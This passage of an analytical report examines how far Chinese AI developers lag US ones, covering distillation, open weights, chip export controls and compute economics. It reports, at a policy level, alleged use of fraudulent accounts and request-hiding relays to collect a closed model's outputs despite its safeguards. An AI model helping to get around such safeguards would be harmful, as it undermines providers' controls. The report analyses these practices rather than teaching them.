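| May 2026 | Digital Watch, on CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, all skills | about 8 months |
| May 2026 | Edwards and Emberson | Open and closed models since January | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, all skills | about 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber skills | about 4 months |
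| July 2026 | Clark, on UK AISI | Open models, cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |

The four- and eight-month estimates from May probably differ mostly because CAISI includes some tests that no developer can have trained on. UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the lag in cyber skills has shrunk.

Claims from the autumn of 2026 seem to conflict with these figures and with each other. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at around 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg's figures as 9% for May and 6% for June. But Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford HAI had found a gap of only 2.7%. The April and May figures can both be right only if they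 measure different things.

A percentage gap in scores is also a poor measure of how far one model trails another in time, and it depends on where the scale starts. According to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the Washington think tank SCSP, Kimi K3 scored 158 on Epoch AI's index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 163. That five-point gap is 3%, but at 14 points a year it is a lag of more than four months. If Epoch AI had set its whole scale 100 points lower, the same five points would be a gap of 8%.

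Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that China was two to three months behind, or about one generation of models. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported on 27 November that the lag could grow to as much as nine months because of tighter chip rules and American efforts to stop distillation. This is a forecast, so it does not contradict a small gap in October.

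Such a forecast could come true if companies release models less often. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to stretch from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing capacity abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each model is four months behind when it comes out, and the lag grows daily until the next release, the lag averages seven months with six months between models and ten months with a year between them. China's overall lag would grow less than Moonshot's, because other companies release models in between.

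### The replications of GPT-3

The GPT-3 paper of May 2020 described the design of the 175-billion-parameter network, the mixture of training text and the amount of compute used. OpenAI kept the weights and training code private. Ben Cottier studied what happened next in *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models* (2022), a set of case studies for the research organisation Rethink Priorities.

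DeepMind finished training Gopher, a model in the same class as GPT-3, in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but did not announce it for another year. Huawei presented a Chinese-language model with 200 billion parameters in April 2021, though it had trained on much less text. Naver in South Korea followed in May 2021 and AI21 Labs in Israel in August.

The first direct copy of GPT-3 that outsiders could study was Meta's OPT-175B, released in May 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. Meta gave the full model only to researchers who applied. In July 2022 an international group led by Hugging Face released BLOOM, which anyone could download, and in August Tsinghua University completed a model with 130 billion parameters.

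Cottier concluded that the main obstacles to building a model like GPT-3 were the cost of compute and a shortage of people with the engineering skill. Information was less of a problem because the GPT-3 paper was public. Most of the followers used GPT-3's general approach in their own projects rather than trying to copy it exactly. Meta's published account of OPT-175B describes practical difficulties that the GPT-3 paper had left out. In two months of training, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and the team had to replace more than 100 machines.

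### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. It said it had trained them to reason at length using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and that they improved with more training and more time to think. It did not explain how the training worked, and it showed users only a summary of the models' raw reasoning.

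Chinese companies followed within weeks with their own reasoning models. DeepSeek put a preview online on 20 November 2024, and Alibaba released the weights of QwQ-32B-Preview on 28 November. OpenAI released the full o1 through its developer service on 17 December. DeepSeek published R1, with its weights and a detailed paper, on 20 January 2025.

R1 scored 139.3 on Epoch AI's index, above o1-mini from four months earlier (136.6) but below the full o1 (142.7).

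The news that reached China was mostly that the approach worked, so DeepSeek's engineers had to work out the method themselves. They started with the company's V3 model, gave it problems whose answers a program could check, and used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to reward correct answers. During training, the model began to reason at length and to go back and correct itself. The paper also describes two methods that failed, a kind of result companies rarely publish.

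R1 came out four months after o1-preview, while an open copy of GPT-3 took about two years, even though OpenAI had published much more about GPT-3 than about o1. By 2024, DeepSeek had a strong base model and engineers who had trained several large models. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and R1 4.0 × 10²⁴ in total, so turning V3 into a reasoning model added less than a fifth to the training compute. A company without a base model would have had to build one first.

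Soon after R1's release, OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs. In the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek denied copying them on purpose but acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3 included many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek could not simply have copied o1's raw reasoning, because OpenAI hid it.

The recipe then spread outside China, much as the original idea had spread into China. The French company Mistral released its first reasoning model, trained with a modified form of GRPO, less than five months after R1.

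### Kimi K3

Moonshot's K3, released on 16 July 2026, is the best recent test of the lag, though its results varied widely across evaluations. It beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building web interfaces in a ranking by Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In Arena's general text ranking, it ranked above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and cost 40% less.

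Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had overturned the usual estimate that Chinese AI trails U.S. AI by six to eight months, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. The blogger thezvi was more cautious in *On Kimi K3*, putting the lag at four months or more, with six as the best guess, and noting that Moonshot's test scores came from running the model at maximum effort.

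Some of these differences come from how each writer measures the lag. K3 scored 158 on Epoch AI's index, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 when it came out on 23 April. Counting from the first model to outscore K3 therefore gives a lag of just under three months. If K3 had scored one point higher, it would have tied GPT-5.5 Pro, and the lag would be counted from Fable 5's release in June, which would make it about a month.

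The government tests are stronger evidence. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports joint tests done before Moonshot released the model's weights. One test used 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The strongest American models took full control of the program in 20 cases on average, while K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it was still dangerous despite being far behind the leaders.

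K3 was one to six months behind on general tests. It was clearly further behind on the cyber tests, though the testers did not give that lag in months.

### Papers and code

Papers and public code spread new methods to other countries, often within hours. The Muon optimizer came out in 2024, and by February 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot had used it to train a large model. Papers rarely include the training data or the know-how.

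Since 2024, many of the advances that spread between countries have come from China. The anonymous blog insufferable.dev's *The AI Race Just Got Awkward* (2026) describes how DeepSeek has cut the memory its models need for stored keys and values. For a million tokens of text, its first model needed 389 gigabytes and V4.1-Flash needs less than one, about 437 times less. DeepSeek published its methods along the way. The blog alleges that Western companies are copying them without acknowledgement. That may well be true, but outsiders can't check because closed companies do not publish their designs.

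### Open weights and the flow out of China

A company that downloads a model's weights gets all of the model's capability at once. If open models are four months behind closed ones, anyone with the hardware to run them can have a model about as good as the best closed model of four months ago. The download doesn't include the training recipe or most of the training data.

Hardware limits who can run K3. At one byte per parameter, its 2.8 trillion parameters alone take up 2.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about twenty Nvidia H200 chips. A government office, university or company can rent that many, but an individual will probably have to pay someone else to run the model.

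American companies use Chinese model weights in their products. Composer 2, which the American coding company Cursor launched in March 2026, started from Moonshot's K2.5, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. Moonshot had released K2.5 only in late January. CAISI also downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and tested it on its own servers.

Developers who choose among many companies' models on OpenRouter use Chinese models heavily. In the 30 days to 7 October 2026, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed about 85 trillion tokens there, more than any other model, China Daily reported. Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash came third with 55 trillion, and the top ten also included Tencent's Hy4 Preview and two models from the phone maker Xiaomi. Most customers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google buy from those companies directly, so these rankings are weak evidence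 about the whole market.

### Hiring

People who move to another country bring know-how that papers leave out, but not the chips, code or colleagues they worked with. Their knowledge also goes out of date as methods change.

Nobody has measured how much capability a single hire transfers. Few of the researchers Sheehan and Zhuang followed returned to China, but one of them founded Moonshot, so a count of moves can badly understate their effect. Tencent hired the OpenAI researcher Yao Shunyu, yet in November 2026 it announced a delay to its next model. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, blamed American limits on chips, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

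Chinese companies can also buy some know-how without hiring anyone. tilmanr and Schaeffer list purchased reinforcement learning environments among the things China gets from the United States. These are ready-made practice tasks, such as a broken program with tests that show whether the model has fixed it. Designing good ones takes a lot of skilled work, and the buyer gets the results of that work.

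### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer starts with a student that has already learned general language from ordinary text and writes a large set of questions in the areas where it is weak. The teacher answers them, and the developer discards bad answers, for instance by running the code or checking the final number. The student then learns to predict each answer one token at a time. If it gives probability q to the token that the teacher wrote next, its error is

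loss = −log q

If training raises q from 0.1 to 0.8, the loss falls from 2.3 to 0.22. Over millions of answers, the student learns to write as the teacher does, including the teacher's steps for solving a problem.

An open-weight teacher gives more information, because the developer can see the probability p that the teacher gave to every possible token and not only the one it chose. The student then learns to match all of them:

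loss = −Σ p log q

The developer can also have the teacher score answers the student generates, as DeepSeek did when it trained V4 with its own specialist models as teachers.

In March 2023, Stanford researchers turned a small LLaMA model into a passable assistant called Alpaca by training it on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model, for less than $600. Two months later, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley tested such imitations in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). Human raters liked the imitations' answers about as much as ChatGPT's, but the imitations had picked up its style more than its knowledge, and they hardly improved on tasks that the copied examples did not cover. A stronger base model trained on reasoning steps and checked answers can gain much more.

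Distillation is also an ordinary technique that companies use on their own models and on open ones. The dispute concerns closed models, whose owners forbid customers from using them to train competing models.

### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic accused four Chinese companies, in statements in February and June 2026, of using about 49,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude, its model. SCSP lists its counts of exchanges, each a question and its answer:

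| Company | Exchanges, at least |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | 13 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 |

The Alibaba figure covers only the six weeks from 22 April to 5 June. The accounts' questions focused on software engineering and long tasks. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. According to SCSP, some customers reach American models through relay services that hide where requests come from.

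These are Anthropic's own counts, and nobody outside the company has verified them. SCSP warns that the use of a relay does not prove distillation. Some of the traffic could also have come from engineers using Claude to write code, and a count of exchanges would not separate that from distillation. The Alibaba denial that SCSP mentions concerned a separate allegation about the supply of chips. insufferable.dev argues that the accusations help American companies by preparing the ground for legal restrictions on their rivals. Anthropic has a stake in the outcome, which is a reason to want outside checks but not evidence that the counts are wrong. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that the company was urging tighter export controls in July while blaming distillation for China's progress.

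Even at face value, the numbers vary too much to support one conclusion about all four companies. If an average exchange had 2,000 tokens, Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges would contain about 58 billion tokens. That is less than 0.2% of the 33 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained V4, so distillation could not replace pre-training. Post-training uses much less data, and 28.8 million good examples could make a large difference there, though DeepSeek's 150,000 could not have done as much. Nvidia generated 3.7 million mathematics answers with DeepSeek's models, about 25 times the number of examples Anthropic says DeepSeek took from Claude. Nvidia did not need fraudulent accounts because DeepSeek's weights are open.

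The Decoder suggested that distillation could explain K3's weak cyber results. American companies block many requests for exploits in the public versions of their models, but CAISI and UK AISI tested the American models with those blocks switched off. A company copying from the public versions would find few exploits to copy. Moonshot may equally have put little effort into cyber skills, which would produce the same results.

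The best evidence for the effect of distillation comes from attempts to stop it. On 17 November 2026, Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs* reported that distillation was spreading in China and could weaken the chip controls. Nine days later, The Business Times reported that countermeasures by OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing Chinese developers. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but the release was delayed. One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation and said the new chip rules could push the release into 2027.

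If that is right, Z.ai depended on answers from American models to finish its largest model. But the account comes from an anonymous source, and a late company has reason to blame someone else. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 that same week, based on an older model a quarter of the size, and said it matched models of two to three trillion parameters. If distillation mattered as much as Anthropic believes, the lag should grow in 2027 as the safeguards improve, unless Chinese companies find ways around them.

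### Leaks and theft

Stolen or leaked weights transfer a model's full capability, just as an open release does. The best-known case is the LLaMA leak of March 2023, though its effect was small in one respect because Meta was already giving the weights to researchers. Stolen documents could transfer more, because they describe methods the owner has never published.

The clearest criminal case involves AI infrastructure. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and the systems that connect them into supercomputers while he was setting up a company in China. No known frontier model came out of the theft. Successful spies do not usually get caught, so the public record can't show how much theft there is. The lack of known cases involving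 training methods is therefore weak evidence that none have occurred.

### Whether secrecy slows followers

In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, data and training method, citing competition and safety. The other leading American companies have since withheld similar details. If secrecy were a strong barrier, followers should have taken longer and longer to catch up.

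Chinese companies took 14 months to pass GPT-4 and about four months to match the first reasoning models, although OpenAI explained little about either. Epoch AI's figures put China about eight months behind at the end of 2025, and estimates for 2026 range from about four to eight months. The lag has risen and fallen since 2024 without a clear trend.

Secrecy may still have had an effect. Over the same years Chinese companies gained experienced staff, strong base models of their own and access to better American models to learn from, so without secrecy the lag might have shrunk to a few weeks. Rivals also learn from a new model's existence that a result is possible, and can stop spending compute on approaches that probably lead nowhere. Customers can question the model and learn what it can do from its answers, even if its owner never publishes how it works.

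Secrecy should protect pre-training better than post-training if rivals can learn about post-training from a model's answers while pre-training methods stay inside the company. This would fit the pattern in Moonshot's K3, which thezvi judged closer to the American frontier in post-training than in pre-training. But pre-training also needs the most chips, so K3 would show the same pattern if Moonshot knew everything its rivals know and had less compute.

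## Which ideas need large amounts of compute

Some of the most important methods seem to save a larger share of compute when the training run is larger, so methods and chips may not be separate inputs. The formula for effective compute treats them as separate, so a method that doubles efficiency counts as a factor of two whether a company has a thousand chips or a million.

### Methods that save more at scale

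Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of about 22,000, according to a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to account for that factor in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started with a small Transformer, replaced one component at a time with its predecessor, and measured how much more compute the network then needed to reach the same error. No component developed after the original Transformer cut compute by half. All the changes together, including the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Including rough published estimates for better data, tokenisers and mixtures of experts brought the total to about 76, far short of 22,000.

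Scale could explain most of the rest. Gundlach's team trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters. To reach a fairly high error, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. To reach a lower error, it needed 29 times as much. The error falls as a power of compute, C^(−α), and α is larger for Transformers (α_T) than for LSTMs (α_L). To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(α_T/α_L), so

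Transformer's advantage ∝ C^(α_T/α_L − 1)

If α_T were 0.09 and α_L were 0.07, for illustration, the advantage would nearly double with every tenfold increase in compute.

The team then extrapolated to the scale of notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations. At that scale, the switch to Transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352, Chinchilla's balance of network size and data by 3.7, and everything else by 2.6, for a combined factor of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add, the first two account for 88% of the total.

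In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so this result extrapolates the measured trend by five orders of magnitude. Few people have tried to tune LSTMs for large runs, and better settings might shrink the gap. The study also stops in 2023 and tests no changes in training data, which Ho thinks explain much of the progress. Models improved in the year before Ho's February 2026 article without much growth in training compute. Better data explains that more easily than methods that need scale do.

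Measured progress also depends on the baseline. According to Gundlach's team, a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers gains about 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs. Compared with ordinary Transformers, the same series gains nothing after the first step, because the mixture of experts cuts compute by a constant factor of two. A company that already uses Transformers therefore can't get the 63% gain from published papers and has to buy more chips.

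### What a method costs to invent

A method whose benefits appear mainly at large scale can still take little compute to invent. Barnett estimated that training all the models in the 2017 Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations in total, and Google's researchers trained them on one machine with eight chips.

Barnett made the same estimate for the other methods in the catalogue of 36 behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3, by adding up the compute used for every experiment in the paper that introduced each one. Nine of the 36 took almost no calculation, because they are faster ways to get a mathematically identical result. Some of these still need many chips to test. Testing ZeRO, which splits the data that training keeps in memory across many chips, took hardware equivalent to about fifty H100s.

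Barnett estimated that researchers could have developed about half of the methods with no more total compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model, and about half on only eight H100s. Barnett concluded that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states. The compute used in these papers has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and if that trend continues, the typical new method in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. Huawei's Horinger site alone already has capacity equivalent to about 80,000 H100s.

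The weakness of this argument is that papers report the experiments that worked. Barnett notes that the estimates leave out failed attempts, earlier research that a method builds on, and later tests at larger scale. This omitted work can use far more compute than the published experiments. Final training runs use a small part of OpenAI's research compute, and *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found a similar pattern at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai after both went public.

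Chips matter less for proposing an idea than for finding out whether to trust it. Large tests are expensive but hard to avoid, because small tests can mislead. Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". If a method looked useless in a small test but would have been valuable in a large run, a company with few chips would discard it without finding out. Muon avoided this because it already looked good on small models before Moonshot tried it at scale.

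### Wider access and a higher frontier

Better methods let more people build a given model, but they don't necessarily shrink the leaders' advantage. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper chips and better algorithms. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a fixed budget can achieve more, so the leaders can improve their models too.

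Suppose one company has 100 units of compute and another has 10, and a new method triples efficiency for both. The smaller company now has 30 units of effective compute and can build models it couldn't build before. The larger company has 300, so the ratio between them is still ten to one.

Pilz and colleagues first assume that everyone gets new methods at once and that budgets stay constant, then drop both assumptions. Leaders have raised their spending faster than others and keep some methods secret, so the gap can widen. Publishing a model's weights can narrow it by giving others a model they could not afford to train. If Gundlach's team is right, scale adds to the leaders' advantage, since a method that tripled a smaller company's effective compute would more than triple a larger one's.

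A smaller company catches up on tasks where performance has an upper limit. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra compute barely improved them after that. Once every good model can do a task, no company can lead on it, as happened with the GPQA science questions.

### How long a tenfold gap in compute lasts

A simple calculation turns the gap in compute into a lag in time. Let the leader have R times the follower's compute. Both companies' compute grows by a factor c each year, and the efficiency of the leader's methods grows by a factor a. The follower gets each method d years late. At time t the effective compute is

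leader: R × cᵗ × aᵗ

follower: cᵗ × a^(t − d)

The lag is the number of years since the leader was where the follower is now. Setting the follower's effective compute equal to the leader's at that earlier date gives

lag = ln(R × a^d) ÷ ln(c × a)

Suppose R is 10, c is 4, a is 3 and d is half a year. The lag is then ln(10 × 3^0.5) ÷ ln(12), or about 14 months. If ideas spread instantly, it is ln(10) ÷ ln(12), or about 11 months. The six-month delay in ideas adds less than three months to the lag because efficiency grows only 1.7-fold in that time, while the gap in chips is tenfold.

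Newer inputs change the result. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's compute spending was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year, so the two companies' compute is growing at a similar rate, roughly 4.5-fold to sixfold a year.

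Ten is still a reasonable value for R when the follower is one of the smaller Chinese developers. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. There are no comparable figures for Alibaba or ByteDance, which probably have more compute than the smaller developers.

Efficiency is the least certain input. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list estimates of three, 3.5 and ten times a year. The highest is Ho's best guess for all stages of training, and Ho gives it an 80% chance of lying between two and fifty. Gundlach's follow-up, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, found only about 1.6 times a year when the amount of data and the size of the model stay fixed. With R at 10 and compute growing fivefold, the lags are:

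| Growth in efficiency per year | Ideas arrive six months late | Ideas arrive at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 15 months | 13 months |
| 3 times | 13 months | 10 months |
| 10 times | 11 months | 7 months |

Most of these lags are longer than the observed one, which Epoch AI put at seven months on average up to the end of 2025. Estimates for 2026 are about four to eight months. Only the fastest efficiency growth, combined with instant diffusion, gives seven months. If efficiency did not improve at all for companies that already had Transformers, the lag would be ln(10) ÷ ln(5) years, or about 17 months. Chinese companies have stayed much closer than that, so they must have gained from better methods and data, or from copying, as well as from more chips.

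This is probably partly because the gap in research compute is smaller than the gap in total compute. OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers, according to Epoch AI. A follower with fewer customers can put a larger share into building models. With R at 5 and efficiency growing tenfold, the lag is 5 to 8.5 months, depending on how quickly ideas arrive.

Distillation also helps. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's capability with about 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher, so a company that trains on a rival's answers gets some benefit from the rival's chips. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to reach a level someone has already reached falls 16-fold to 60-fold each year. This is much faster than most estimates for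 the frontier, though distilled models may account for part of the difference. The formula omits this difference because it assumes both companies use the same methods at different times.

If efficiency grows tenfold a year and compute fivefold, effective compute grows 50-fold a year, or about 3.7-fold in four months. To trail by only four months, a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips would have to get about 2.7 times as much out of each chip as the leader does. Distillation could plausibly provide that gain, but the lag may also be longer than public tests indicate, since CAISI estimated a longer one from private tests.

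The formula also assumes that the gap in chips stays constant. If the leader's compute grew fivefold a year and the follower's 2.5-fold, the gap would double every year. If efficiency also grew tenfold a year, the lag would lengthen by about two months a year.

### Does scarcity breed efficiency?

A shortage of chips may make researchers better at using the ones they have, and DeepSeek is the obvious case for testing this. *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT), says that Chinese companies responded to the export restrictions with innovations of their own.

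DeepSeek's narrow experts, MLA, GRPO and the compressed attention in V4 all save memory or calculation, as one would expect from engineers who were short of chips.

But companies with plenty of chips have looked for the same savings. MLA is one of a series of methods that reduce the keys and values a model must store, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) credits the series with making long texts practical. An attention layer normally has many "heads", each with its own keys and values. Shazeer, at Google, proposed in 2019 that all the heads share one set, and in 2023 another Google team let small groups of heads share. DeepSeek went further in 2024 by storing one compressed vector from which the model recovers every head's keys and values. Google had more AI chips than almost anyone when its researchers did the earlier work. Any company that serves many customers wants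 cheaper answers, whether or not a government limits its chip supply.

Selection bias is another problem for the theory that chip scarcity spurs invention. Most universities and many companies have far fewer chips than DeepSeek, and few of them have produced similar methods. DeepSeek is famous because it succeeded, so its record can't show what scarcity does to a typical team. We also don't know what its engineers would have invented with ten times as many chips.

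*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists being able to test more ideas as one of the benefits of compute. For example, if one idea in fifty works, a company with enough compute for 100 tests would find two good ideas, and a company with enough for 1,000 would find twenty. The real advantage is probably smaller, because teams try their most promising ideas first.

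A shortage of compute seems more likely to change what researchers look for than to increase how much they find. Barnett expects that under tight limits, researchers would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner, and turn to methods that need less compute. This could help a country that can't get chips, especially if leaders neglect such methods. But Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that distillation, hiring and other spillovers probably do not make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

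There is little evidence to settle which ideas need large amounts of compute. It depends partly on how easily skilled people can substitute for experimental compute. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this from changes in wages and chip prices, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive and suggest a cheap alternative: asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone did little, China's growing number of AI researchers would be a poor substitute for chips.

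### When models design the experiments

AI systems now do part of this research, so chips run some of the researchers as well as the experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI development, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested proposed each experiment and interpreted the result, while a separate, fixed model wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on one H100. Jaffe and Sherburn also gave 24 human experts the same conditions and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

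Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 needed 2.3 times less compute than the experts to reach a given score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human's. Among the leading models, this efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. The models' final scores relative to the experts' have doubled about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

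The conditions favoured the models, because every problem had a quick, reliable score and used a single chip, far less compute than a frontier training run. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested roughly halved, though four problems are too few to be sure of that. Models also repeated experiments less often than the best humans, so they were worse at telling a real improvement from luck.

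Jaffe and Sherburn found no truly new method among 540 of the models' submissions, most of which tuned or combined published ideas. The same was true of the human submissions, so the result reflects the limits of working for 40 hours on one chip more than a weakness particular to AI. Choosing which problems to work on is a separate skill, which *TasteVal* does not test. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Human researchers would agree about 77% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

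Even so, compute can now supply some of the judgement that used to come only from people. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, its efficiency rose by an estimated 38% and its cost by 53%, though the interval for the efficiency gain includes zero. The leading companies already use a great deal of this AI labour. Epoch AI found that the value of the coding agents used by OpenAI's researchers has recently been doubling about every month.

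AI models could greatly change where new ideas come from. In 2025 more elite AI researchers worked in China than in the United States, but that lead will matter less if models do more of the work of designing and running experiments. New ideas will then tend to come from wherever there are enough chips to run both the models and their experiments. Chinese companies can also use models as researchers, but their own models are some months behind. If the three-month doubling continued and applied to Chinese models as well, a four-month lag would leave them about 2.5 times less efficient at choosing experiments. Combined with a tenfold shortage of chips, that would be a 25-fold disadvantage in effective research compute. This calculation is an illustration based on a short trend, and the same models would also help Chinese companies get more out of the chips they have.

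A leader's advantage would become much harder to overcome if each improvement in its models sped up research enough to produce a larger improvement next time. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this would require each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared, though they think the effect has been growing.

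Adding chips may also bring diminishing returns. In a July 2026 report in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that even millions of automated researchers could be limited by how well they can divide their work and combine the results. Some experiments can't begin until others have finished, and adding researchers doesn't remove that wait. If Trammell is right, a company with ten times the chips would make less than ten times the progress, and followers would find it easier to keep up than the ratio of chips suggests.

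## The argument for chip export controls, premise by premise

If a developer with fewer chips stays some months behind, a government can hold back a rival by limiting the rival's access to chips. The United States has been trying this with China since 2022. It has changed the rules almost every year, and its officials have given several reasons for them.

### Four years of changing rules

Until 2022, US policy on key technologies was to stay a couple of generations ahead of rivals. Sullivan (2022) rejected this for advanced chips in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, saying the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". BIS issued the first controls three weeks later, on 7 October. *Seismic Shift*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, described them as an attempt to slow China's development dramatically, if not freeze it.

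The October 2022 rule required a licence to sell China the fastest AI chips, parts for supercomputers, or equipment for making advanced chips. Applicants could expect a refusal if they wanted to supply Chinese-owned factories that made processors at 14 or 16 nanometres or finer. Officials explained the rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Alan Estevez, who ran the bureau, wanted to keep "sensitive technologies with military applications" from China's military, intelligence and security services. Another official cited the surveillance of Chinese citizens.

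That rule restricted a chip only if it was fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia therefore sold China the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the test for connections. It also limited computing power per unit of chip area, so that a company could not get around the rule by selling several small chips in place of a big one. The bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) summarises the package, which also covered sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said the purpose was military, but the law firm Akin's *Department of Commerce Issues New Export Controls on Semiconductors* (2023) gives a broader purpose, describing the controls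 as aimed largely at Chinese frontier models.

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the licence requirement to the whole world. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) let companies from eighteen allied countries and territories go on buying chips almost freely, kept the strict existing limits on China and other countries under US arms embargoes, and set quotas for everyone else. The rule also introduced controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), Jeffery Kessler, the new head of BIS, called it ill-conceived but promised to go on "keeping the technology out of the hands of our adversaries".

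US policy then changed several times. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip the company had designed to fit under the 2023 limits. The government relented in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of its revenue from these sales. Chinese regulators then questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it. After a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's peak computing speed.

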